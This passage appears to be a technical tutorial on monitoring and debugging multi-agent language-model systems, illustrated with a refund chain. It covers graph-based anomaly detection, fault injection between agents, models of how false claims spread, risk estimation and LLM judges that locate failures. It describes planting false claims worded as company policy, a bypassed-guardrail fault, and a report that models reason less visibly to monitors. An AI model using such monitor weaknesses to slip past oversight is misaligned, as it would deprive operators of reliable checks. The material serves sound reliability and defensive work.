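Most of these methods depend on normal messages following a stable pattern. The refund chain has one, with eight edges in a known order. But in many systems an orchestrator picks agents during the run, or each agent finds partners by reading their agent cards, so two correct runs of the same request can have different graphs.

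Past traffic is less useful in such a system. With 20 agents there are 380 possible sender-receiver pairs, and some legitimate pairs may talk only once a month. If the monitor raised an alert for every new pair, many alerts would be about agents that had found a sensible new way to divide the work.

One remedy is to learn several kinds of normal run. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns each run into a graph with different edges for order in time, delegation, data flow and communication between agents. One network summarises what happened at each step, and another summarises how the steps connect. Both learn only from good runs and altered copies of them. Some copies still follow the rules of normal work, while others break them, for example by giving an agent a job outside its role.

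The system then groups the good runs into K typical patterns and scores a new run by its distance from the nearest one:

```
S(G) = min over k of ‖z(G) − c_k‖²
```

Here z(G) is the list of numbers that summarises the new run, and c_k is the centre of pattern k. Comparing a run with the nearest pattern matters when normal runs differ widely. Suppose simple questions take 4 messages and difficult refunds take 16. The average is 10, so a monitor with a single average would classify a strange run of 10 messages as normal. With two patterns, the same run is 6 messages away from either.

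Skynet had high recall and a false-alarm rate below 1% on three public collections of attacks and failures, but the good runs used to train it came from a fourth collection. A detector tested this way can gain some of its score by recognising which collection a run comes from. A shop's good and bad runs all come from the same chain, so the shop should measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic. When its agents adopt a new legitimate pattern, the shop will get alerts until it retrains the detector.

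When agents can choose which other agents to message, it is more practical to restrict the few steps that can do damage. Whatever route a request takes, the shop can require that only the refund agent calls the refund service, that a lookup of the same order comes first, and that the run stops after a set number of messages. These rules would still allow a pointless detour through five agents unless it reached the message limit.

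## How a fault at one hop spreads through the chain

A permitted edge can carry a wrong order number as easily as a right one, so the graph shows where a fault can go. Whether the fault spreads depends on whether a later agent accepts and uses it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls this adoption. It defines an agent as having adopted a false claim if the agent's output implies the claim, or if its conclusion would no longer hold without the claim in its input.

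An agent that repeats a wrong value only to report it hasn't spread the fault. If the refund agent writes "The evidence is for A1072, but the customer wrote A1027", its message contains the wrong number but stops the fault from spreading. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a judge that missed this distinction in a test with three travel-planning agents, one of which had the wrong destination in its instructions. When other agents reported the error, the judge counted it as theirs.

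A fault can also spread without any repetition, as the payment for A1072 shows:

| Hop | What the message contains | What has happened to the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Order number A1072 | The planner has written one wrong value |
| 3 | A lookup of A1072 | The order agent has used it |
| 4 | Floor lamp, 89.00 EUR, delivery date | The database has added correct facts about the wrong order |
| 5 | The same facts and the report of damage | A complaint about one lamp now supports a refund for another |
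| 6 | 89.00 EUR for A1072 | The refund agent has acted on it |
| 7 | "Accepted" and a refund number | The reply depends on the wrong number but doesn't contain it |
| 8 | A confirmation for the chatbot | The chatbot will tell the first customer that the money is coming |

A search for "A1072" would miss hop 7. The message at hop 5 also looks better supported than the planner's bare number, because it contains several details that agree.

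Delays like this between a mistake and its visible effect are normal. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analysed 95 runs and found a median of five recorded hops between the origin of a fault and its first symptom. Typically, an agent formed a false belief, sent it to another agent, and one of them acted on it. In one of the systems, 90% of the runs contained evidence against the false belief, but no agent used that evidence. The customer's message at hop 1 is evidence of this kind.

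### Planting faults between sender and receiver

Fault injection means planting known faults in a running system to see what they do. Engineers have long tested hardware and cloud services this way, because many real faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Zhou and colleagues applied it to messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. Their method works as follows:

1. A program called an interceptor sits between the sender and the receiver. In a clean run, it forwards every message unchanged.
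2. In a matched run with the same task, model and layout, the interceptor withholds, delays or alters one message. It doesn't touch the agents' own reasoning.
3. The researchers check that the fault reached its target. It did in 15,882 of 16,200 planned runs, and they excluded the rest.
4. They follow the affected information through the trace. Altered content counts as having a consequence only if a later agent accepts or uses it. A lost message counts if some action can't finish without it.
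5. They score the final result separately.

The clean runs show which tasks would have failed anyway. The faults affected three kinds of message: requests for work (like hop 2), results returned by a tool (like hop 4), and evidence sent to an agent that checks or decides (like hop 5). The 100 tasks covered online shopping, website administration, the forum site Reddit, software repair and office work.

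Of the runs with a fault, 89.4% had a recorded consequence and 80.2% failed. The researchers planted a fault in every one of these runs, so these are not failure rates for ordinary services. In 1,457 runs, the fault affected later work but the task still succeeded.

Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failures. Of these, 20.7% were silent, with large differences between types of fault:

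| Planted fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Valid message with content missing | 76.2% |
| Readable message with changed content | 26.3% |
| Outdated message sent again | 10.0% |
| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost evidence, or evidence past its deadline | 0% |

Some program eventually detects a lost message, but a receiver can process an incomplete one as usual. The missing evidence at hop 5 belongs in the first row. These figures also depend on what the tested systems checked. A schema that required the evidence fields would have made many of the silent failures visible.

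The study also tested faults in the network itself separately. Damaged packets never led an agent to accept altered content, and duplicated packets never showed up as repeated requests, although retries did produce them. These results suggest that a shop that finds a changed order number or a double payment should check its agents and retry rules before the network.

### A second path for the evidence

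Zhou and colleagues ran every task in three layouts:

| Layout | Route of the evidence | Success under faults |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Worker → verifier → decision agent | 3.3% |
| Hierarchical | Worker → supervisor, which also decides | 3.2% |
| Flat | As in the sequential layout, plus a copy from the worker straight to the decision agent | 53.0% |

The difference is real but is little evidence about layouts in general. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the evidence on its way to the next agent, and in the flat layout a copy left the worker before the interceptor could change it. The flat layout raised success by about 66 percentage points when the evidence message was lost, but the difference was below 0.7 points when a request or a tool result was lost, which happened before the paths separated.

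The scoring also contributed to the very low figures, because some tasks counted as failed whenever the expected evidence had not arrived.

Still, an intact copy helped far more than a different model. In a matched set of 1,408 cases, switching to the flat layout rescued 19.3% to 27.0% of failed runs, while switching the model rescued 0.2% to 4.5%.

The second path mostly prevented visible failures. Silent failures occurred in 17.6% of all runs in the sequential layout and 16.6% in the flat one. Because the flat layout had far fewer visible failures, more than half of its failures were silent.

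In the refund chain, the second path has to begin before the fault. If the order agent also sent its evidence to the chatbot, both copies would be about A1072. But if the chatbot sent the customer's original message to the refund agent, the refund agent would have both numbers.

### Why position and task change the damage

Losing a message does little harm if the chain can get the same information again. The website administration tasks show this most clearly. With the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, the success rates after one lost message were:

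| Layout | Lost request | Lost tool result | Lost evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Hierarchical | 94.6% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Flat | 87.0% | 75.9% | 94.4% |

In these tasks, the agent works through web pages in a loop. Of 110 sequential and hierarchical runs that lost a tool result, 82 later received another table from the website, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 received no further table, and all of them failed. The worker sent its evidence after the loop had ended, and no run made another tool call after that, so only the extra copy in the flat layout could replace what was missing.

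The Reddit, software and office tasks had no such loop. After a lost request or tool result, none of their matched runs succeeded.

In the refund chain, the order agent can query the database again if the record at hop 4 doesn't arrive. If the order agent's own message at hop 5 gets lost, the refund agent has to detect that it's missing and request it, because the order agent has already finished.

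The task also determines which kind of fault is worse. In the flat layout, changed content made 99.6% of the shopping tasks fail but only 3.1% of the software tasks. Missing content made 53.0% of the shopping tasks and all of the software tasks fail. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how each task uses evidence. The software tasks require explicit evidence for the final decision, so they fail when it is missing. In the shopping tasks, the action on the website may already have succeeded when the fault changes the evidence used to accept the result.

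An operator can't take a ranking of faults from another service, then. A refund is sensitive to both kinds.

### A model of how a false claim spreads

Xie and colleagues describe the spread of one false claim with equations similar to those for an epidemic. The model needs four quantities:

- *s<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*.
- *a<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if agent *i* reads messages from agent *j*, and 0 otherwise. Together these numbers form the matrix *A*.
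- β, the spread rate, is the probability that an agent with the claim passes it to a given reader in one round.
- δ, the decay rate, is the probability that an agent drops the claim in one round.

Sender *j* has the claim with probability *s<sub>j</sub>*, so it fails to pass it on with probability 1 − β*s<sub>j</sub>*. If the senders act independently, the probability that they all fail is the product of these terms, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 minus that product. For example, if two senders both have the claim and β = 0.5, the reader adopts it with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

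An agent that already has the claim keeps it with probability 1 − δ. An agent without it can adopt it from its senders. Adding the two cases gives the update equation:

```
s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − ∏_j (1 − β a_ij s_j(t))]
```

At the start, all the probabilities are small. The factor 1 − *s<sub>i</sub>* is then close to 1, and products of two small probabilities are negligible. This leaves a linear equation for the list **s** of all agents' probabilities, where *I* is the identity matrix:

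```
s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ) I + β A] s(t)
```

Repeated multiplication by a matrix makes a quantity grow or shrink at a rate set by the matrix's largest eigenvalue. The spectral radius ρ(*A*) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of *A*. The growth factor per round is therefore 1 − δ + βρ(*A*), and the claim spreads if this exceeds 1, which means:

```
β ρ(A) > δ
```

If five agents all read each other's messages, each has four senders and the spectral radius is 4. Xie and colleagues estimated β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 for this layout. Multiplying β by the spectral radius gives 1.48, about 60 times δ, so a claim that starts with one agent should soon reach the rest.

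The same researchers then tested six common agent frameworks by planting an outdated notice in the first agent's instructions. In five of them, including some with a reviewer, every agent adopted it. In two systems where all messages pass through a central agent, a claim planted there reached every agent, while one planted with an ordinary worker reached only 9.7% of agents in one system and 15.9% in the other.

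These tests make it easy for a fault to spread, because agents are supposed to follow their instructions. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely affected the final result in most settings. When they presented it as company policy or as approved by an administrator, it affected the result in 85% to 100% of runs in five of the six frameworks. The spread rate β of a chain therefore varies with how the claim is worded.

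#### The one-way chain

The condition fails for the simplest layout. In the refund chain, the planner's mistake has to pass from agent to agent three times, at hops 2, 5 and 8. If the chatbot's final answer counts as a separate step from its first message, no agent ever reads a message from further down the chain, and the matrix is:

| Reader | Planner | Order agent | Refund agent | Chatbot's answer |
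|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Planner** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Order agent** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Refund agent** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Chatbot's answer** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each multiplication by this matrix moves the claim one place down the chain. Four multiplications move it past the end, so *A*<sup>4</sup> = 0. Every eigenvalue is therefore zero, and so is the spectral radius. The condition becomes 0 > δ, which is never true, so the chain appears safe at any spread rate.

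For one-way chains, Xie and colleagues estimated β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005. If each agent writes once, the planner's mistake survives all three hops with probability 0.92<sup>3</sup>, or 78%. The condition doesn't capture this risk because it describes whether a claim multiplies as messages keep circulating, whereas the wrong order number only has to reach the refund agent once.

The figure of 0.92 is a rough guide. It comes from 20 trials in which five agents passed along a random codeword. The researchers checked only whether the exact codeword appeared in the output, so the figure measures copying rather than belief. When they fitted the model to logs of real attacks on two chain frameworks, β was 0.985 in one and 0.593 in the other, which would give survival rates of 96% and 21% over three hops. Xie and colleagues describe their condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated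 prediction of risk.

A constant rate per hop is also too simple. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 wrong figures in a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text. The share of wrong figures still present was:

| Researcher | Analyst | Writer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96.8% | 92.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |

The survival rate was about 95% at the first hop, 71% at the second and 92% at the third. The overall rate was 63%, lower than the 78% that the constant rate gives. Most of the loss occurred when the writer turned the analysis into a short narrative, and the writer may simply have left out some figures.

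The surviving errors also became harder to recognise. In a related experiment, GPT-4o flagged 72.0% of the wrong figures in the researcher's text but only 50.9% in the final report. By then, a wrong cost figure had become a growth rate and a sentence about rising costs, much as the wrong order number became a floor lamp for 89.00 EUR.

#### What one feedback loop changes

Now suppose the refund agent may ask the order agent for more evidence. This adds a 1 to the matrix, because the order agent can now read messages from the refund agent. A claim can pass back and forth between them indefinitely, so the spectral radius rises from 0 to 1. With the same rates, the condition becomes 0.92 > 0.005, and the model predicts early growth by a factor of 1.915 per round.

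The loop gives a false claim more chances to be accepted. If the refund agent has a 60% chance of accepting the claim each time the order agent makes it, the chance that it has accepted rises to 84% by the second round and 94% by the third.

But the refund agent may also use the loop to find the mistake. The model represents this poorly because it uses a fixed correction rate, regardless of what the agents learn. The administration tasks in Zhou and colleagues' study succeeded because the loop brought in new information from the website. Similarly, when the refund agent asks for confirmation, the extra round can correct the mistake if the order agent checks the customer's words, but the order agent will answer A1072 again if it only rereads the planner's message.

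Xie and colleagues' own test does not show a sudden change either. They gave each pair of neighbours in a one-way chain a 30% chance of a reverse link, and the codeword reached 82% of the agents, compared with 92% in the plain chain. The chain may have had only one reverse link, or none, so this is weak evidence about loops. It does show that the condition is a poor guide to how far a claim spreads in a short run.

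It is more useful to treat a loop that runs a limited number of times as a longer chain. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, do this by making every call to an agent a separate node. One extra round then becomes: order agent, refund agent, order agent again, refund agent again. They run each task with and without a planted error and estimate how much of a change in an agent's input reaches its output. If *W* contains these effects for every link, the total effect along all paths is:

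```
I + W + W² + … + W^L
```

Here *L* is the number of links in the longest path. For a one-way chain, the powers of the matrix eventually become zero, as above, but this method adds up their effects before that happens. It needs no threshold between safe and unsafe systems.

The predictions ranked test conditions well, with a correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a direct estimate that ignored the steps in between. They predicted the size of each effect less well, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly below the direct estimate's 0.25 to 0.26. Yu and colleagues suggest about 100 measurements per agent, which a shop could collect in a test environment.

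### When later agents correct an error

An agent can correct a mistake only if it has another source of information. In Yu and colleagues' tests, an error in the input that all agents shared lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, while an error in a single agent's input lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. The wrong order number starts with one agent, but it behaves more like a shared error because every later agent relies on the planner's message.

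A message from another model can lead a model to a wrong answer even when it already has all the evidence it needs. In *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a single hand-over, giving the receiving model sufficient evidence and comparing its answers with and without the message. Across five models and five sets of questions, the message turned 297 of 2,667 correct answers (11.1%) into wrong ones. The highest rate for one model on one set was 32%.

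The researchers examined 82 of these changes. In 77, the receiver had adopted the sender's specific wrong answer rather than just being confused by the message.

The average of 11.1% understates the danger of a wrong message, because it includes questions on which the sender was right. On one set of database questions, the sender was wrong 92 times. GPT-4o mini got 17 of those questions right on its own, but only 6 when given the sender's wrong message.

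Gong and colleagues labelled the message as unverified tool output, told the receiver to prioritise its own evidence, and had it answer before it saw the message, but none of these remedies reliably protected the correct answers. In the reasoning they examined closely, receivers typically cited the right evidence but still gave the sender's answer. Telling the receiver exactly where the error was helped most, and a general warning helped less.

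This suggests the shop shouldn't rely on the refund agent to notice two conflicting order numbers. Ordinary code should compare them and report any conflict.

Messages also corrected many errors, and they were most useful when the receiver would have failed alone. Sometimes even a wrong message helped. In 22 cases, the model Kimi K2.6 gave a wrong conclusion but the receiver did better than it had alone. In 86% of those cases, the right answer appeared somewhere in Kimi's reasoning.

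Sakib and Das (2026), in *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, found a similar mix of gains and losses when two older models exchanged their reasoning on multiple-choice questions. In cybersecurity, the weaker model corrected 20 of its answers and changed one from right to wrong. In networking, the stronger model corrected five and changed six from right to wrong. A model that is usually right has few errors for another model to help it correct, and many right answers that it could be persuaded to change.

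Longer chains can also reduce errors when every agent sees the original request. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel et al., 2026) tested chains of up to three models in which each one received the original prompt and all earlier answers. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents had removed some correct material along with the errors.

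In Singh and Pawar's chain, by contrast, the reviewer had no source documents, so it could check only whether the report was consistent with itself. The share of wrong figures fell by just five points at that step. A final reviewer in the refund chain would have the same problem if it saw only the evidence for A1072.

### Estimating inherited risk during a run

Planting faults in a chain shows how it behaves on average. To judge whether a particular result, such as a refund, depends on an earlier mistake, an operator needs an estimate for each message.

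Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, calculate one while the chain runs. The risk *r* that an agent's output is wrong depends on its own uncertainty *u*, the risk *r<sub>p</sub>* of each message it received, and the probability α<sub>*p*</sub> that it accepted that message if it was wrong:

```
r = 1 − (1 − u) × ∏_p (1 − α_p r_p)
```

The output is right only if the agent makes no mistake of its own and adopts none from its senders, so the formula multiplies the chances of avoiding each mistake. The uncertainty can come from the model's stated confidence or from its token probabilities. The agent reports how far it accepted each message.

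Suppose the planner has an uncertainty of 5%, the order agent and refund agent have 2% each, and both accept what they receive with probability 0.9:

| Agent | Own uncertainty | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 5% | 5.0% |
| Order agent | 2% | 6.4% |
| Refund agent | 2% | 7.7% |

Looking only at the refund agent would give a risk of 2%. If the refund agent had questioned the evidence and reported an acceptance of 0.2, the estimate would fall from 7.7% to 3.3%.

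On mathematics, medical and programming questions, the formula raised AUROC by an average of 6.10% relative to the agent's own uncertainty. The largest gains were well above that average, such as one model's rise from 0.600 to 0.791 on medical questions, but in a few cases the score fell.

The formula relies on agents to report their own acceptance, but Gong and colleagues' results show that a model can cite the right evidence while following the wrong message. It also treats errors from different senders as independent, so if two agents repeat the planner's wrong number, the formula counts one mistake as two separate risks.

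*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, October 2026) proposed an estimate that also accounts for how the receiver responded. In Liu and colleagues' formula, a riskier sender can never make the receiver's output look safer, but that output may deserve more trust if the receiver has visibly found and fixed a mistake.

A small network reads a numerical summary of the task, both agents' roles and both messages. It returns two adjustments to the receiver's risk: *d*<sub>0</sub> for the case that the sender was right, and *d*<sub>1</sub> for the case that it was wrong. The method weights them by the sender's estimated risk:

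```
r = σ( b + Σ_p [ (1 − r_p) d0_p + r_p d1_p ] )
```

Here *b* is the receiver's own risk on a log-odds scale, and σ converts the total back into a probability. Suppose *b* is −2, or a risk of 12%, and the sender is wrong with probability 0.3. If the receiver seems to have copied the sender, the adjustments might be −0.5 and +2, and the risk rises to 15%. If it seems to have checked and corrected the message, the adjustments might be −0.5 and −1, and the risk falls to 7%.

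Compared with a method that read only the receiver's text, reading both messages raised AUROC by about 0.05 on average. In sequential chains, which most resemble the refund chain, the gain was about 0.02. Carrying the risk forward from earlier agents, instead of using only the last sender's uncertainty, raised average AUROC in those chains from 0.631 to 0.655.

Like the distance scores for whole runs, these estimates are only good enough for choosing which runs to review. They were tested only on question-answering tasks, using small models with at most 4 billion parameters. The method also needs training runs in which someone has labelled each agent's output as right or wrong.

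The method also needs the receiver's answer, so it can't produce a warning before the refund agent reads the evidence. Ganguly and colleagues apply it to completed runs. A shop could probably still use it before paying a refund, by scoring the refund agent's draft at hop 6 while the program holds the draft back.

Sakib and Das's runtime indicator, from June 2026, is simpler. It compares the reasoning of two agents that worked on the same question:

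```
distance = 1 − similarity(reasoning 1, reasoning 2)
```

A large distance between two agents is meant as a sign that at least one of them may be wrong. Sakib and Das report how exchanging reasoning changed the answers, but not whether a large distance predicted a wrong answer. Using the measure in a refund chain would also require a second agent to decide the same claim, since the agents in such a chain normally do different jobs.

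All these estimates depend on some sign of doubt, disagreement or correction in the run. If the planner swaps two digits with full confidence and every later agent works normally with the number it receives, the estimated risk will stay low all the way to the payment.

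## Using language models to read traces and find where a failure began

A monitor that measures uncertainty can't detect a mistake an agent makes confidently, but the mistake may leave a contradiction in the trace, such as the different order numbers at hops 1 and 2 of the failed refund. A shop can't pay people to read every trace, so it may want a language model to do it.

The model can do three tasks, and a model that does one well may do another badly:

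| Task | Right answer for the payment to the wrong customer | What the model needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the run fail? | Yes | The request and the final state of the shop's records |
| What kind of fault was it? | A changed value in a readable message | A list of fault types with definitions |
| Where did it begin? | With the planner, at hop 2 | What each agent received and wrote |

### What the model reads and returns

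The prompt contains the customer's request, the agents' roles, the trace and an instruction about the form of the answer. A common way to find where a failure began is to ask the model which agent made the error, at which step, and why. To find the kind of fault, Zhang and colleagues asked the model for a ranked list of fault types, each with a short reason that cites spans. Citations are useful because a program can check that the spans exist.

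Traces are often too long to use whole. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentChaosBench, from the five applications in which they had planted faults. Its median trace has about 108,000 tokens and its longest about 638,000. They therefore reduced each span to a single line, which turned one span of 13,802 characters into 245. In this form, part of the failed refund might look like this:

```
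id   kind  name       status  seconds  chars  repeats  preview
s02  chat  chatbot    OK      0.8      82     x1       Customer reports that the lamp from orde…
s04  chat  planner    OK      1.1      118    x1       Lamp from order A1072 reported broken on…
s08  tool  get_order  OK      0.2      105    x1       {"order_id": "A1072", "item": "floor lam…
```

The preview cuts off the customer's order number, so the shop should add a column for order numbers or let the model open the full text of any span.

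Shortening the traces did not reduce accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' own tests. DeepSeek-v4-pro, the strongest model they tried, identified the right fault in 24.8% of cases from the shortened traces and 21.6% from the full ones. Reading all the traces cost $1.91 when shortened and $16.45 in full.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so any written reasoning in a trace may become less informative.

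### Did the run fail?

A language model can miss a failure in a fluent transcript as easily as a person can. Naagarajan and Streif gave Mistral Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, the transcripts of the 660 customer-service runs on which they had tested activations. They asked it to rate each run's chance of failure from 0 to 100. It answered 100 for 640 runs, including all 64 successful ones, and 0 for the other 20, all of which had failed.

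They then asked the model for a yes or no answer and used the probability it gave to "yes" as the score. The AUROC was 0.433, slightly worse than guessing.

This result came from one fairly small model with one prompt, but Advani's tests of false successes had a similar result. They used five judges and five prompting strategies, and no combination of judge and strategy exceeded an AUROC of 0.65.

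Naagarajan and Streif explain that the transcript often doesn't show whether a run succeeded, because a successful run can end with the same polite hand-over to a human as a failed one. A shop should therefore give the model a record of what the refund service actually paid, and to whom. The model then only has to compare the payment with the customer's message.

### What kind of fault was it?

AgentChaosBench, published in August 2026, tests this second task. It contains 275 traces, with 25 for each of the ten planted faults and 25 clean runs. The model reads one trace at a time and chooses among eleven answers, including "no fault", so guessing would be right about 9% of the time.

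DeepSeek-v4-pro's first choice was right in 24.8% of the faulty runs, compared with 13.6% to 19.2% for four smaller Qwen models with up to 14 billion parameters. In the cases where there was a correct component to name, DeepSeek named it 31% of the time, and got both the component and the type right 22% of the time. Zhang and colleagues didn't test any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so stronger models may do better.

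The average conceals large differences between faults. The table gives the number of runs, out of 25, in which the right type was among DeepSeek's first three choices:

| Fault | Found | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Failing tool | 24 | An error status |
| Timed-out delegation | 23 | An error status |
| Slow tool | 11 | The duration |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | 10 | The intended agent |
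| Slow delegation | 7 | The duration, though the agent's own work also varies |
| Corrupted tool output | 4 | The correct output |
| Call to the wrong tool | 3 | The intended tool |
| Repeated identical call | 2 | The repeat count |
| Bypassed guardrail | 1 | The policy and the request |
| Oversized response | 0 | The usual size |

More than half of the correct answers (47 of 85) came from the two faults that produce an error. The results for repeated calls are more surprising, because the short version prints the number of repeats on the line. Zhang and colleagues left rule-based detectors for later work, but an operator could give the model the result of an exact check for repeated calls.

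Qwen3-14B correctly labelled 24 of the 25 clean runs as fault-free, DeepSeek 22, and the smallest model only one. A high score on clean runs is limited evidence of accuracy, because a model that always output "no fault" would get all 25 right.

A model's answer can also change between readings of the same trace. When Zhang and colleagues repeated DeepSeek's test with its randomness setting at zero, 48% of its first choices changed, although overall accuracy stayed within a percentage point. An operator should therefore have the model read an important trace several times before acting on its answer.

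#### What a clean run adds

A tool response of 30,000 characters may be normal for some requests but not others, so in a second test Zhang and colleagues also gave the models the clean run of the same input.

This raised Qwen3-14B's detection rate by 55 percentage points for oversized responses and 35 points for slow tools. Across all faults, the model included the right type among its first three choices 10.7 points more often. The smaller models gained less, and Zhang and colleagues report no such test with DeepSeek.

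The clean run did not help the model find a bypassed guardrail. Suppose the shop has a guardrail that should block refunds for lamps delivered more than a year ago, but a fault makes it return "pass" every time. The trace contains a guardrail span marked "pass", as it would after a proper check. In the benchmark, the guardrail had also returned "pass" in the clean run, so the two records matched. To find this fault, the model needs the shop's policy and the delivery date, and has to redo the check itself.

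The models were slightly worse at recognising corrupted output, by 5 to 15 points, when they were also given a clean run. They had two different outputs to compare, but nothing in plausible text consistently indicated which differences mattered.

The shop can use this method on its daily replays, with yesterday's run as the reference. A live refund has no clean run to compare it with, but the shop could give the model the usual durations, sizes and receivers for each hop. That would probably provide much of the same benefit for slow tools and oversized responses, but nobody in these studies tested it.

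### Where did the failure begin?

Attribution means naming the agent and the step at which a failure began. For the payment to the wrong customer the answer seems obvious, but researchers use definitions that lead to different steps:

| Definition of the decisive step | Step in the failed refund |
|---|---|
| The earliest step whose correction would let the run succeed | Hop 2, where the planner wrote A1072 |
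| The point at which recovery fails because an agent responsible for checking misses the error | Hop 6, if the refund agent's role included comparing order numbers |
| The earliest change to the records after which the right result is out of reach | The payment that hop 6 triggers |

Each answer suggests a different repair: a better prompt for the planner, a better check by the refund agent, or a hold on the payment. The operator has to choose one definition of where a failure began and include it in the prompt for the model that reads the trace. Otherwise that model may be marked wrong for a sensible answer to a different question.

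#### What full traces changed

Who&When, the first benchmark for failure attribution, appeared in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with one responsible agent and one decisive step. Automatically assembled teams produced 126 fairly short runs, and a hand-built system produced 58 much longer ones. Naagarajan and Streif quote Who&When's best accuracies for identifying the decisive step as 0.255 on the shorter runs and 0.088 on the longer ones.

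This was difficult partly because the records contained only what the agents wrote. Suppose the order agent sends its evidence without the report of damage. The agent may have dropped the report, or the surrounding software may have cut it from the agent's prompt. The output is the same in both cases, so developers need to see the agent's input to know which component to repair. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) judged in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that, for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, developers couldn't reliably locate the failure from outputs alone.

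A new benchmark contains 220 failures from three agent systems, with every agent's input and configuration and a copy of the system that can be rerun. A model that could look up steps as needed identified the step where the failure began in 30% of cases with the full record and 17% with outputs only. It identified the right agent in 66% and 54% of cases, respectively. Removing only the inputs caused most of the drop in step accuracy, lowering it to 19%.

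Chen and colleagues also compared ways of presenting the full trace:

| How the model reads the trace | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trace at once | 62.2% | 28.1% |
| One step at a time, until it finds an error | 60.9% | 16.7% |
| Choosing the half with the error, again and again | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Looking up steps as needed | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Looking up steps, then rerunning the system from suspect ones | 66.7% | 33.3% |

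Repeatedly halving the trace to find where the failure began works poorly, probably because one wrong choice permanently discards the half containing that step. Rerunning the system helps a little because it can rule out a step that only looks wrong. A shop would have to use a dummy refund service for these reruns to avoid issuing real refunds.

These tests also gave the model the correct result of the task. Without that result, the best method's step accuracy fell to 27.6%. An operator investigating a customer's complaint usually knows what should have happened, but one scanning yesterday's refunds doesn't.

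Early mistakes can be especially hard to find. In traces from Magentic-One, where one orchestrator directs the other agents, models located 52% of the failures that began in the last third of a run but only 8% of those that began in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning error often has no visible effect until later work fails. The planner's wrong order number is this kind of error.

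#### What several annotators changed

People also disagree about where failures begin. The experts in Chen and colleagues' study labelled the runs separately before they settled uncertain cases together. Their agreement on the step where the failure began was 0.64 on a scale (Krippendorff's alpha) where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) keeps experts' disagreements about what caused a failure instead of resolving them. Three experts read 289 runs and marked every step they considered a cause of failure. Of the marked steps, only 16.2% were marked by all three experts, 27.8% by two and 56.1% by one.

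The researchers ranked the steps of each run by votes. They then had a model read each run three times and ranked its choices in the same way. They compared the two rankings using nDCG, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and gives most weight to the top places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs by a hand-built system, where random rankings scored 0.13, and 0.79 on shorter runs by automatically assembled teams, where random rankings scored 0.31.

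In and colleagues conclude that models had seemed weak at attributing failures because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer. This is only partly convincing, because a ranking earns credit for including several plausible steps, and a good score therefore doesn't show that the model can name the one that needs repair. The result does support giving an engineer a short list of suspect steps.

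The best lists came from combining one reading from each of three different models. These lists scored up to 0.50 and 0.82, better than those from three readings by the best single model.

#### What trained sequence models changed

A network much smaller than a language model can also rank the steps, in a fraction of the time. In *StepFinder*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) turn each step into an embedding, read the sequence in both directions with an LSTM network, and score every step. They trained the network on about 4,200 failed runs, most of which a language model wrote as variations of real failures.

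On Who&When, StepFinder identified the step where the failure began in 29.6% of the short runs and 23.0% of the long ones. GPT-4o's best results were 20.1% and 7.5%. With settings that balanced several measures, StepFinder's top three choices included the correct step in 60.3% of the short runs and 30.5% of the long ones.

The scores favour early steps because Zhu and colleagues assume that later oddities are often consequences of an early mistake. Removing this preference lowered accuracy on Who&When by about three points. The preference would hurt accuracy in a chain whose failures tend to begin late.

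Training on one kind of system doesn't transfer well to another. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a network that also uses each agent's role and history. It found the right step in 63.3% of test runs from the collection it had trained on, but in only 20.1% of Who&When's runs. StepFinder's accuracy, after training on the same collection, fell from 52.7% to 19.0%.

When Jiang and colleagues added the network's scores to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's prompt, the model's step accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%, far above what the network achieved alone. The scores probably narrow the search to a few plausible steps, which the model can then read to rule out the wrong ones.

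#### What newer language models changed

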